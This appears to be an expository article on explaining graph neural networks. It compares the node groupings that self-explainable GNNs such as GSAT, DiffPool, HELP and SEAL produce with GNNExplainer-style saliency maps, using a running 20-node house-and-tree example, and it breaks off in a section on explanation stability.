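# Comparing a graph neural network's own node groupings with post-hoc explainer saliency maps

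## Graph neural networks and two ways of explaining them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that connect pairs of them. Molecules can be represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can social networks and records of payments between accounts. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*, list drug discovery, fraud detection and recommendation among the uses of machine learning on graphs. A GNN may predict that a molecule causes mutations without showing which atoms led to the prediction. There are two ways to find out. Some GNNs divide the nodes into groups as they make a prediction, and these groups can be used to explain it. For other GNNs, a separate method can score the nodes or edges afterwards by how much they seem to matter. When a prediction has both kinds of explanation,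 people may check whether they pick out the same nodes and be inclined to trust them if they do.

### Graphs and message passing

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual notation, in which a graph is a pair $G=(V,E)$ of nodes and edges. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The matrix $X$ holds the node features, with one row of numbers per node. If the nodes are atoms, a row might give the element and the charge.

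The running example is a small graph with 20 nodes and 21 edges. Nodes 1 to 5 form a "house", whose six edges make a triangle on top of a square. Node 1 is the roof, nodes 2 and 3 are the shoulders, and nodes 4 and 5 are the bottom corners. Nodes 6 to 20 form a binary tree with node 6 as its root and nodes 13 to 20 as its eight leaves. Another edge connects corner 4 to leaf 13. The label to predict is "contains a house", and graphs without a house have a plain ring of five nodes in its place.

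The house comes from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), whose paper *GNNExplainer* introduced the best-known method for explaining a trained GNN. They attached 80 houses to a random graph of 300 nodes, and in other datasets they attached rings and grids to a binary tree. In Ba2Motif, a set of 1,000 synthetic graphs often used to test explanations, the task is to tell whether a graph contains a house or a ring. Such data is useful because whoever built the graphs knows which nodes determine the label.

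Most GNNs compute by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were instances of one scheme. Every node $v$ starts with a state $h_v^0$, which is its row of features. In each round it collects a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and computes a new state from the sum and its own old state:

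$$h_v^{t+1}=U_t\Bigl(h_v^t,\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} M_t(h_v^t,\,h_u^t,\,e_{uv})\Bigr).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. Training adjusts the message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$, which all nodes share.

A simplified version with no trained parameters shows what the rounds do. Every node starts with the single feature 1, each message is the neighbour's state, and the update adds the messages to the node's old state. After one round, a node's state is 1 plus its number of neighbours. The table follows four nodes that have two neighbours each.

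| Rounds | Roof (node 1) | Bottom corner (node 5) | Tree root (node 6) | Leaf beside the house (node 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 38 |

The roof of the house and the root of the tree are indistinguishable for two rounds, because their neighbours also have equal numbers of neighbours. The information that separates them comes from farther away and arrives in the third round. In general, a node's state after $t$ rounds depends only on the nodes within $t$ steps of it. Richer node features reduce the number of rounds needed. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) gave each node in Ba2Motif the number of edges and triangles it belongs to. With that feature, nodes 1, 2 and 3 in the running example would be distinguishable from the other nodes before the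 first round.

### From node states to a prediction

What happens to the final states depends on the task, and *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) sets out the two main cases. In node classification each node has a label of its own, and the model predicts it from that node's final state. The original house dataset was of this kind: the model had to say whether a node was the top, middle or bottom of a house, or no part of one. In graph classification the whole graph has one label. The model must first pool the states of all nodes into a single summary, by means of a readout function $R$:

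$$\hat{y}=R(\{h_v^T \mid v\in G\}),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so $R$ must give the same result in whatever order the states come. Sums, averages and maxima all do.

The running example is graph classification, where pooling makes explanations harder to find. When a GNN with three rounds of message passing labels a node, only nodes within three steps can affect the label, so Ying and colleagues could restrict their search to that neighbourhood. Pooling removes this restriction because every node contributes to the summary. They also point out that the part of the graph that explains the prediction need not be connected.

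Running the stripped-down model for one round and summing the states gives 62 for the house graph, with 18 from the house nodes and 44 from the tree nodes. A graph with a ring in place of the house has one edge fewer and gives 60. A classifier that answers "house" whenever the total exceeds 61 is therefore right on every graph built this way, but it only counts edges. Deleting any one of the 21 edges, whether in the house or far out in the tree, lowers the total to 60 and changes the classifier's answer.

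### Intrinsic explanations and post-hoc explainers

An intrinsic explanation is one that the model itself outputs or computes while predicting. The most common design is the self-explainable GNN, which has two parts. An extractor $e$ selects part of the graph, and a classifier $g$ predicts from that part, so the whole model is $f(G)=g(e(G))$. The two are trained together, and the selected part serves as the explanation. A post-hoc explainer is a separate method that identifies which parts of the input mattered to a trained model, without changing the model's weights. It usually produces a saliency map, which gives a score for each node, edge or feature.

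The main argument for intrinsic explanation is that the explanation is part of the model's computation. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) makes this argument for models that add up one contribution per part of the input. The importance scores of such a model are the terms it sums to produce its output, whereas a post-hoc method has to estimate contributions by changing the input and observing the result. The edge counter above is a model of this kind, and its total is exactly the 18 from the house plus the 44 from the tree. A self-explainable GNN offers a weaker but still attractive guarantee. If the classifier receives only five nodes, the other fifteen can affect its answer only by influencing which nodes the extractor selects.

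Post-hoc explainers have the advantage of working on many existing models. GNNExplainer, for example, works on any GNN that computes by message passing, without retraining or changes to the architecture. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) give practical reasons for explaining a model after training: doing so cannot make it less accurate, regulated industries such as banking already audit models after building them, and a court may ask about a decision long after the model made it. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most GNN explainers that look for the evidence behind a prediction are post-hoc methods for single inputs, and that self-explainable GNNs are a recent addition.

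Both approaches have drawbacks. Kakkad and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods may extract features that only happen to correlate with the task, and that self-interpretable models often lose accuracy in exchange for interpretability. A quantity that the model itself computes can also be a poor explanation. Some GNNs compute attention weights, learned numbers that set how much each neighbour's message counts, and people have treated these as explanations. Ying and colleagues object that an edge has the same attention weight whichever node the model is labelling, though the edge may be essential for one node's label and irrelevant to another's.

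### Faithful and plausible

An explanation should be true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model used to make its prediction. Plausibility is how well the explanation convinces people or, for synthetic graphs, how well it matches the pattern known to determine the label.

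In the running example, an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. Suppose that in the training data most houses sit on trees and most rings sit on another base, such as a ladder. A GNN can then predict "house" because it has detected the tree. An explanation that highlights nodes 1 to 5 would be highly plausible but quite unfaithful. Most people would think an explanation that highlights the fifteen tree nodes was a mistake, even though it would be faithful.

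Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, built a dataset to study this shortcut. It has three motifs in equal proportions and three bases, and in the training data each motif appears on its favoured base with a probability that the experimenter sets. If that probability is 90 percent and the remainder is split evenly between the other two bases, a model that uses only the base is right 90 percent of the time. In the test data the pairing is random, so the same model would be right about a third of the time, but its training accuracy would not reveal the problem. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) uses the shortcut to test explainers, by training a GNN on data with this bias and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

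A model can miss the intended pattern even without such a bias in the data. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) introduced a method that generates graphs a model confidently assigns to a given class. The researchers applied it to a classifier with 99.6 percent test accuracy, trained to recognise several motifs, including a variant of the house called House-X. The graphs generated for House-X did not contain the motif, and they suggested that the model was using only the number of neighbours of each colour that each node had. To test this, the researchers made eight false motifs that fit the suspected rule and attached each to the same 5,000 base graphs. The classifier labelled between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs as House-X, depending on the false motif, compared with 4,990 for the real one. An explanation that pointed to House-X would therefore have identified the right nodes without revealing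 the rule the model applied to them.

Sometimes the model needs only part of the motif. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, trained a GNN on the original house dataset and fed it fragments. For the shoulder nodes, the triangle alone or the square alone led to the correct label in nearly all cases, as did the full house. A model can also identify a class without learning its motif. *DT+GNN* (2022), a GNN made of decision trees whose rules one can read directly, was trained to distinguish houses from rings. It learned only what a house is and classified rings as "not houses". Highlighting the ring in a ring graph would look sensible but would not describe how this model classifies the graph.

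So a match with the known motif measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also separate plausibility from faithfulness in human judgement. They argue that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. They also think it is futile to ask for perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere. They want faithfulness graded by degree instead. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

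Jacovi and Goldberg argue that intrinsic explanations, though part of the model's computation, must face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Calling a method inherently interpretable, they write, is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their example was attention, which several papers had by then cast doubt on. Later work on GNNs supports their warning. Christiansen and colleagues tested self-explainable architectures on four datasets and concluded that it is hard to call them faithful by design. In many cases, a random part of the graph, of the same size as the model's explanation, did as well or better. The explanations can be unfaithful because the extractor sees the whole graph before it selects anything. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extractor can infer the label from one set of nodes and pass a different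 set to the classifier.

Suppose a self-explainable GNN labels the 20-node graph correctly, groups its nodes, and selects the house (nodes 1 to 5) as the explanation. A post-hoc explainer run on the same model gives its five highest scores to the triangle (nodes 1, 2 and 3) and two tree nodes close to the house (nodes 9 and 13), so the two explanations share three nodes. Madsen and colleagues hold that a correlation between an intrinsic and a post-hoc method "can therefore provide validation of both methods". If the model bases its label on the triangle, each explanation contains the evidence plus two irrelevant nodes. But the three shared nodes do not rule out the possibility that the model based its label on the tree and passed the house along as a signal.

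## What it means for a model to expose its own partition of nodes

A partition divides the nodes of a graph into blocks $B_1,\dots,B_K$ so that every node belongs to exactly one block. A GNN exposes its own partition if it computes one as a step in its prediction and a user can read it. In the 20-node example, the blocks were the house and the tree, and the house was the selected block, which serves as the explanation.

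GNNs form such groupings in different ways, and the differences affect any comparison with a saliency map. The prediction may depend on only one group or on all of them. Messages may have carried information between groups before the model formed them. The model may or may not indicate which group mattered, and many partitions, unlike saliency maps, contain no ranking.

### Selecting one part of the graph

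The self-explainable design $f(G)=g(e(G))$ produces two blocks, the part that the extractor $e$ selects and the remainder. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced a version called GSAT. Its extractor runs a GNN on the whole graph and turns the states of each edge's two ends into a probability $p_{uv}$. In each training pass it keeps the edge with that probability and otherwise drops it. The classifier then runs the same GNN, apart from the last layer, on the thinned graph. Training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of a penalty, which is a sum over the edges. An edge that the extractor keeps with probability $p$ adds

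$$p\,\ln(p/r)+(1-p)\,\ln\bigl((1-p)/(1-r)\bigr).$$

The penalty is zero when every probability equals $r$, which Miao and colleagues set to 0.7 by default. It is 0.36 for an edge that is certain to be kept and 1.20 for one that is certain to be dropped. If an edge doesn't help the prediction, its probability therefore moves towards 0.7. The probability approaches 1 only if losing the edge at random would hurt the prediction. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest probabilities. GSAT doesn't limit their number, because relevant parts vary in size. For example, some of the chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble are a single chlorine atom, while others contain ten carbons.

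Suppose training on the running example ends with GSAT keeping each of the six house edges with probability 1 and each of the other fifteen with probability 0.7. The six top-ranked edges are then exactly the house. But each training pass also keeps 10.5 of the other edges on average, and all twenty nodes stay in the graph because GSAT removes only edges. So the classifier receives much more than the explanation, though the randomness limits how far it can rely on any one of the other edges.

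Miao and colleagues prove that a subgraph which determines the label is an optimal choice under the information-theoretic objective from which they derive the penalty. The proof assumes that the label also determines the subgraph, apart from independent noise. This assumption fails when two different motifs share a label. The proof also concerns the ideal objective, which a trained network may not achieve.

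GSAT scores edges, so getting a block of nodes requires converting the result, usually by taking the endpoints of the selected edges. Replacing one selected edge with another can then change the size of the block. For example, if the edge connecting nodes 4 and 13 replaced the edge between the two shoulders, the block would gain node 13 and lose no nodes, because both shoulders have other selected edges.

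Wu and colleagues built DIR to find evidence that holds up when the base changes. The model keeps a fixed share of each graph's edges, choosing those with the highest scores. A share of one quarter, rounded up, happens to suit the running example, since it gives six edges for the house graph and five for the ring graph. But if the same house is attached to a tree of 31 nodes, the graph has 37 edges and DIR has to select ten, at least four of them outside the house. During training, DIR takes graphs apart and recombines the pieces, aiming to keep the selected part informative whatever accompanies it.

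A model can divide the graph in this way and still predict from all of it. *TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a GNN to rank edges as though it were building each graph outwards from an essential core. Training pushes the core and the remainder to differ in their connected components and cycles. The same GNN then processes both parts together to predict the label, so the architecture does not prevent the remainder from determining it.

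### Clusters that feed the next layer

Pooling by clusters began as a way to make GNNs more accurate. Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*, introduced DiffPool, which merges nodes into clusters, treats each cluster as a node of a smaller graph, and repeats. One GNN computes node states $Z$, and another computes an assignment matrix $S$ with a row for each node and a column for each cluster:

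$$Z=\mathrm{GNN}_{\text{embed}}(A,X),\qquad S=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{GNN}_{\text{pool}}(A,X)\bigr).$$

The softmax makes the entries in each row positive and their sum 1, so $S_{vk}$ is the share of node $v$ that belongs to cluster $k$. The features and adjacency matrix of the smaller graph are

$$X'=S^{\top}Z,\qquad A'=S^{\top}AS.$$

In the running example, let $Z$ hold the node states after one round of the simplified model, and let $S$ assign the house wholly to one cluster and the tree wholly to another. Then

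$$X'=\begin{pmatrix}18\\44\end{pmatrix},\qquad A'=\begin{pmatrix}12&1\\1&28\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries 12 and 28 are twice the number of edges inside each cluster, and the 1 is the edge between the two clusters. The model then works with two nodes instead of twenty.

In practice the assignments are soft, and one obtains a partition by putting each node in the cluster where its share is largest. The partition therefore hides some of what the clusters contain. If node 13 belonged 40 percent to the house cluster and 60 percent to the tree cluster, the pooled features would be 19.2 for the house and 42.8 for the tree. The partition would still put node 13 in the tree block, as before, although part of its state would be pooled into the house cluster.

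The prediction passes through all the clusters, and DiffPool does not weight them by importance. The grouping also depends on more than the label. Ying, Morris and colleagues found the assignments hard to learn from the classification task alone, so they added two terms to the training loss. One compares $A$ with $SS^{\top}$, which rewards putting neighbours in the same cluster, and the other rewards rows of $S$ that assign each node almost entirely to one cluster. Both terms favour such clusters whether or not those clusters help prediction.

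Even so, the clusters need not be connected. Nodes with the same features and the same surroundings get the same row of $S$ however far apart they are. In the running example, if all nodes start with the same feature, the roof, bottom corner 5, the tree root and leaf 13 are indistinguishable after two rounds of message passing. A pooling GNN with two rounds must therefore put all four in the same cluster, so training cannot make the house a separate cluster.

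Noutahi, Beaini and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Sparse Graph Representation Learning with Laplacian Pooling*, observed the same thing in molecules, where DiffPool gave identical assignments to symmetric atoms that were far apart. Their alternative, LaPool, picks as cluster centres the atoms whose features differ most from those of their neighbours, and can favour nearby centres when it assigns the rest. Its clusters looked more like chemical fragments. But to find which atoms had led the model to predict a toxic fragment, they had to use a separate post-hoc method, integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one. A GNN with no clusters did better on that test than DiffPool.

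People have nevertheless read importance directly from the assignment matrix $S$. In *Multiple instance learning with graph neural networks*, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2019) applied DiffPool to collections of texts, where a collection is positive if it contains at least one positive text. They published heat maps of $S$ for three collections and concluded that the model could locate the important texts or separate positive from negative ones. They chose this task because the correct label of each text was known, and they marked the positive texts with boxes on the heat maps. Without the boxes, a reader could see that the model grouped some texts together, but not which cluster the classifier relied on.

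### Clusters as concepts

Other designs treat clusters as concepts, meaning patterns that recur across many graphs. HELP, introduced in *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (Jürß, Magister and colleagues, 2023), runs several GNN layers and then applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the node states of a whole batch of graphs. Within each graph, it merges nodes in the same cluster if a path within that cluster connects them. Two copies of a chemical group at opposite ends of a molecule thus become two nodes with the same concept, whereas DiffPool would tend to merge them.

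After one round of the simplified model, the nodes of the running example have only three different states, corresponding to one, two or three neighbours. With three clusters, HELP would reduce the 20 nodes to 14. Seven leaves and four nodes with two neighbours would stay single, and the rest would merge into $\{2,3,4\}$, $\{7,9,10\}$ and $\{8,11,12\}$. The house would be split into three pieces, and its largest piece would share a concept with two pieces of the tree. More rounds and better features would improve the result, but the example shows that this kind of clustering groups nodes by similarity, and similar nodes may well be spread over the motif and the background.

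HELP passes the smaller graph through further GNN layers and pools everything that is left, so again no group has its own weight. To learn how concepts combine into a label, Jürß and colleagues train a decision tree on the list of concepts in each graph. The tree shows that the concepts are enough to predict the label, but it is a different model from HELP, which may combine them differently.

*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) goes further by predicting the label from cluster scores alone. The model assigns nodes softly to $K$ clusters, then processes the graph again once per cluster with the nodes reweighted by membership. It turns each cluster's pooled state into an importance score between 0 and 1, and these $K$ scores are the only input to the prediction.

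They also measured whether the model uses its clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the membership shares of the nodes with a share of at least $1/K$ in it, and then averaged over clusters. The result is close to 1 if every cluster has nodes that belong almost entirely to it, and $1/K$ if all nodes are in one cluster and the others are empty. They compared their model with a concept-based GNN that used DiffPool.

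| Dataset | $K$ | $1/K$ | Subgraph Concept Network | GNN with DiffPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Grid-House | 4 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| STARS | 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| House-Colour | 4 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Mutagenicity | 10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Reddit-Binary | 10 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

On five of the six datasets, the DiffPool version scores exactly the same as a model that puts every node in one cluster. It still classified 99.2 percent of the STARS graphs correctly, so high accuracy is no evidence that a model has found a useful partition. The Subgraph Concept Network's high scores should also be discounted somewhat, because its training loss includes a term that rewards even use of the clusters. Those scores show that the clusters are distinct, but not that their boundaries are in the right places.

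The cluster with the highest importance score is not always the one that explains the prediction. In one Grid-House graph, the cluster that contained both motifs scored 0.76, but the clusters of background nodes scored between 0.55 and 0.74. In a House-Colour graph, the cluster with the green house that determines the label had the lowest score of all, 0.03. Magister and colleagues explain that nothing in the model ties importance to high values, so the final layer can use a score near 0 as its signal.

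### Fixed fragments and leakage between groups

SEAL, from Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, does not learn its partition. Chemical rules cut each molecule into fragments such as rings and side chains before the GNN runs. The model adds up the node states in each fragment $F_i$, turns the sum into a single number with a small neural network, and adds the numbers:

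$$c_i=\mathrm{MLP}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in F_i}h_j\Bigr),\qquad \hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i+b.$$

The constant $b$ absorbs the average prediction, which would otherwise be spread over the fragments. Here the prediction passes only through the groups, and each group's contribution has a size and a sign.

$c_i$ can also reflect atoms outside fragment $i$, because the states $h_j$ come out of message passing and may already contain information from other fragments. In the running example, only one edge joins the house and the tree, and the simplified model only adds, so we can count the leakage exactly. After one round, the house states sum to 18, of which 1 came from the tree. The tree's share is 5 out of 65 after two rounds and 23 out of 235, or about 10 percent, after three. By the third round, every house node contains some information from the tree. A trained GNN could amplify that tenth and suppress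 the rest, in which case its "house" block would reflect the tree instead of the house.

Musiał and colleagues address this by using separate weights for messages within a fragment and messages between fragments. The training loss includes a penalty on the size of the between-fragment weights, multiplied by a setting $\lambda$. If those weights were all zero, each contribution would depend only on its own fragment. They choose the highest $\lambda$ that does not make predictions significantly worse.

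Their experiments on synthetic tasks indicate how leakage affects the contributions. They scored how well the contributions picked out the atoms known to determine the label, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the task was to detect phosphorus, the score rose from 0.91 with no penalty to 0.99 with the strongest. When it was to count rings, the score rose from 0.87 to 1.00, while predictive performance fell from 0.99 to 0.97. When it was to detect a family of compounds known for giving false results in drug screening, the penalty lowered the explanation score from 0.83 to 0.77 and predictive performance from 0.99 to 0.95, presumably because the relevant patterns extend over several fragments, and they set $\lambda$ to zero for this task. These scores mainly measure plausibility, but if leakage had been blurring the contributions, one would expect scores to rise when messages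 between fragments shrink, as they did in the first two tasks.

Fixed fragments have another limitation that no penalty can remove. In the boron task, the score stayed at 0.88 for every value of $\lambda$ because boron often sits inside a larger fragment that the rules do not split.

Selection models can also leak, though at a different point. GSAT's classifier computes new node states from the thinned graph, so it doesn't receive the extractor's node states directly. But those states determine which edges the extractor selects, and Azzolin and colleagues found that the selection itself can carry information about the label. If a model's classifier received the extractor's node states instead, it would get information about the whole graph even if the model selected only five nodes.

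### Exact node contributions and learned patterns

Some models need no partition because they give each node an exact contribution. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) builds a GNN whose layers together compute a linear function of the node features for any given input, with weights that depend on that input. The output for a class is then a sum with one term for each feature of each node, and adding the terms for node $i$ gives its score $s_i$. *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (2024) is also additive, but it passes each feature through its own small network, weights the results by the distance between nodes, and adds them up.

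In such models, contributions still add up exactly when nodes mix, but someone has to decide which node gets the credit. Suppose leaf 13 in the running example had a feature of 5 instead of 1. After one round, the state of its neighbour, node 4, would be higher by 4. One can credit those 4 units to the tree, where they started, or to the house, where they ended up. The total is the same either way. *B-cos GNNs* credits the node that had the feature. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (2025), which extends the additive design to sets of graphs, defines a node's contribution as everything that arrives there from all nodes, weighted by distance. Two contribution maps of the same model can therefore differ even though both are exact.

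*Graph Mixing Additive Networks* also shows that exact contributions are not always available for individual nodes. When the model combines several graphs non-linearly, it gives only a total for the whole set. The same limit applies inside a SEAL fragment. The small neural network acts on the sum of the atoms' states, so it gives an exact number only for the fragment as a whole. Dividing that number evenly among the atoms would produce something that looks like a saliency map but shows detail the model does not supply.

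Prototype networks and graph kernel networks explain a prediction by resemblance. A prototype network compares the input with typical patterns learned for each class. A graph kernel network compares it with small learned graphs, using a similarity function that, for example, counts the walks they share. Either can give a similarity score, such as 0.9 for resemblance to a house, but the score describes the whole graph. To find which nodes are responsible, one has to search for the subgraph that best matches the pattern, or measure how the similarity changes when nodes are removed. The nodes found this way depend on the settings of the extra step. Some designs combine prototypes with clustering. GIP, described by Magister and colleagues, clusters the nodes before comparing the clustered graph with its prototypes, so it also has a partition.

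### From a partition to a selected block

A partition alone doesn't show how important each group is. For example, suppose a model divides the running example into the house and the tree, with pooled features 18 and 44, as in the DiffPool calculation. If a ring replaces the house, the features are 16 and 44. If a ladder of 16 nodes replaces the tree, the base's feature is 61. Three different classifiers could take these same pooled features as input, the third trained on biased data in which rings are always attached to ladders.

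| The classifier answers "house" if | House feature set to 0 | Tree feature set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| the motif's feature exceeds 17 | answer changes | no change |
| the two features add up to more than 61 | answer changes | answer changes |
| the base's feature is below 50 | no change | no change |

All three models label the graph "house" and expose the same partition, but one uses the house, one uses only the tree, and one uses both blocks. Anyone comparing this partition with a saliency map must choose which block to compare. If they choose the house because it looks like the right answer, the comparison measures plausibility.

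One way to choose a block is by the weight the model gives it, such as GSAT's edge probabilities, the cluster scores of a Subgraph Concept Network or the contributions in SEAL. If $w_k$ is the weight of block $k$, this selects the block with the largest $w_k$, or the largest $|w_k|$ if weights can be negative. The weights come from the model's own computation, so this needs no extra work. But a weight may not measure what its name suggests, as the green house with a score of 0.03 showed. A block's size can also distort its weight. The classifier that adds the two features gives the tree a weight of 44 and the house 18, mostly because the tree has three times as many nodes. Per node, the house has the larger weight, 3.6 compared with 2.9.

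The other way is to remove each block in turn and see how much the output changes:

$$\Delta_k=f(G)-f(G_{-k}),$$

where $G_{-k}$ is the graph without block $k$, or the same computation with the block's pooled feature replaced. The selected block is the one with the largest $|\Delta_k|$. This also works for DiffPool and HELP, which have no block weights. The result depends on the replacement, however. The classifier that looks only at the base does not react when the tree's feature becomes 0, because 0 is below 50 as well. Replacing 44 with the ladder's 61 changes its answer at once.

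For SEAL the two methods agree by construction, because setting $c_k$ to zero changes the output by exactly $c_k$. Musiał and colleagues recommend this over deleting atoms, which would give the model an incomplete molecule unlike anything in its training data. But after $c_k$ is set to zero, the neighbours' contributions still include the messages that fragment $k$ sent them. Deleting the atoms removes those messages too, so its effect on the output can differ from $c_k$, and the difference grows as more information passes between fragments.

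## How GNNExplainer and other post-hoc methods produce a saliency map

Post-hoc methods compute the scores in a saliency map in different ways. GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. Gradient methods measure how strongly the model's output responds to changes in the input. The two approaches can highlight different nodes for the same model and graph even when both work as intended, so the choice of method affects how well a saliency map can match the model's own partition.

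### GNNExplainer's objective

GNNExplainer starts from a trained GNN and one of its predictions. Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\bigl(Y,(G_S,X_S)\bigr)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. With two labels, it is 0 if the model gives one label a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. $H(Y)$ does not depend on the subgraph, so the task is to find a subgraph, within a size limit, that makes the entropy of the model's prediction as low as possible.

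The 21 edges of the running example allow about 2.1 million subsets, and each additional edge doubles that number. Ying and colleagues therefore give each edge a weight between 0 and 1, and the GNN multiplies the messages passing along the edge by that weight. Gradient descent can then adjust all the weights at once. The mathematical justification for replacing subsets with weights assumes that the model is convex. Neural networks are not convex, so Ying and colleagues defend the method by pointing to the quality of its results.

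Entropy is also low when the model is certain of a label other than the one being explained. Suppose the prediction to explain is "house", but some subgraph makes the model 99 percent sure that the graph contains a ring and leaves 1 percent for "house". The entropy would be only 0.06. To explain why the model predicted a particular label $\hat y$, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the cross-entropy, $-\ln P(\hat y)$, which would be 4.6 for that subgraph.

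### Masks, penalties and thresholds

The edge weights come from a mask $M$, with one unrestricted number per edge. The sigmoid function $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns each number into a weight $\omega_e=\sigma(M_e)$. The usual loss, as He, Mishne and colleagues (2025) write it in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, has three terms:

$$L(M)=-\ln P(\hat y\mid G_\omega)+\alpha\sum_{e}\omega_e+\frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{e}H(\omega_e),$$

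where $G_\omega$ is the weighted graph and $H(\omega)=-\omega\ln\omega-(1-\omega)\ln(1-\omega)$. The cross-entropy keeps the prediction intact. The size penalty, with strength $\alpha$, makes every edge cost something. The entropy penalty, with strength $\beta$, is highest at a weight of one half and so pushes weights towards 0 or 1.

GNNExplainer can also learn a mask for the node features. Setting a feature to zero is a poor test of its importance if zero is an informative value, so Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values drawn from the data. The *gnn_explainer* source code in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, just multiplies the features by the mask. Users can choose one mask value per node, per feature, or per feature of each node.

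The optimisation runs again for every prediction. It produces soft scores, which a threshold turns into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to that of the known motif for their synthetic graphs, and to ten for real data. In the running example, a user who asked for six edges because a house has six would already have supplied part of the answer.

### How the size penalty and the random start shape the map

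An edge keeps a high weight only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it adds in penalties. PyTorch Geometric sets the size penalty's coefficient, $\alpha$, to 0.005 by default. If a model uses a thousand edges and each lowers the cross-entropy by 0.003, the size penalty for keeping any one of them exceeds its benefit, although together they may determine the prediction. PyTorch Geometric's documentation recommends adjusting $\alpha$ to the average number of neighbours in the dataset.

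The random start matters most in small graphs. PyTorch Geometric draws the initial mask values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes. For the running example that is 0.32. The library normally stores an undirected edge once in each direction, so the mask has 42 entries. By default $\beta$ is 1. For an entry that hardly affects the prediction, the slope of the loss is therefore

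$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\omega_e}\approx 0.005-\frac{M_e}{42}.$$

If $M_e$ exceeds 0.21, the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the weight of an edge that the model hardly uses. About a quarter of such entries start above 0.21. If the model uses only the house, seven or eight of the 30 entries for the other 15 edges will rise.

Irrelevant edges can also score higher than edges that matter. The default is 100 steps of Adam, an optimiser that moves each entry by about 0.01 per step as long as the gradient keeps its sign, so an entry moves by about 1 in total. An irrelevant entry that starts at 0.3 ends near 1.3, which gives a score of 0.79, while a relevant entry that starts at −0.3 ends near 0.7, which gives a score of 0.67. Doubling $\alpha$ reduces the share of irrelevant entries that drift upwards to about 9 percent. In a graph with 100 nodes and 100 edges, the cut-off for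 drifting upwards is about seven standard deviations from the mean, so the problem disappears.

The edge counter from the first section, which predicts "house" if the summed states exceed 61, is an extreme case. Every edge contributes equally, so the optimiser raises all the weights together, and their final order depends almost entirely on their random starting values. The six highest-weighted edges would therefore be an arbitrary set, and another run would produce a different one.

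### Unstable explanations of accurate models

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested how much GNNExplainer's results vary. They trained three common kinds of GNN (GCN, GAT and GIN), with one to four layers each, to distinguish Erdős–Rényi from Barabási–Albert random graphs with 300 nodes. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges join nodes at random. Barabási–Albert graphs grow node by node, and new nodes tend to attach to those that already have many neighbours. Each node had four features: its number of neighbours, the average number of neighbours its neighbours have, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined to each other), and its core number (the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours within that subgraph).

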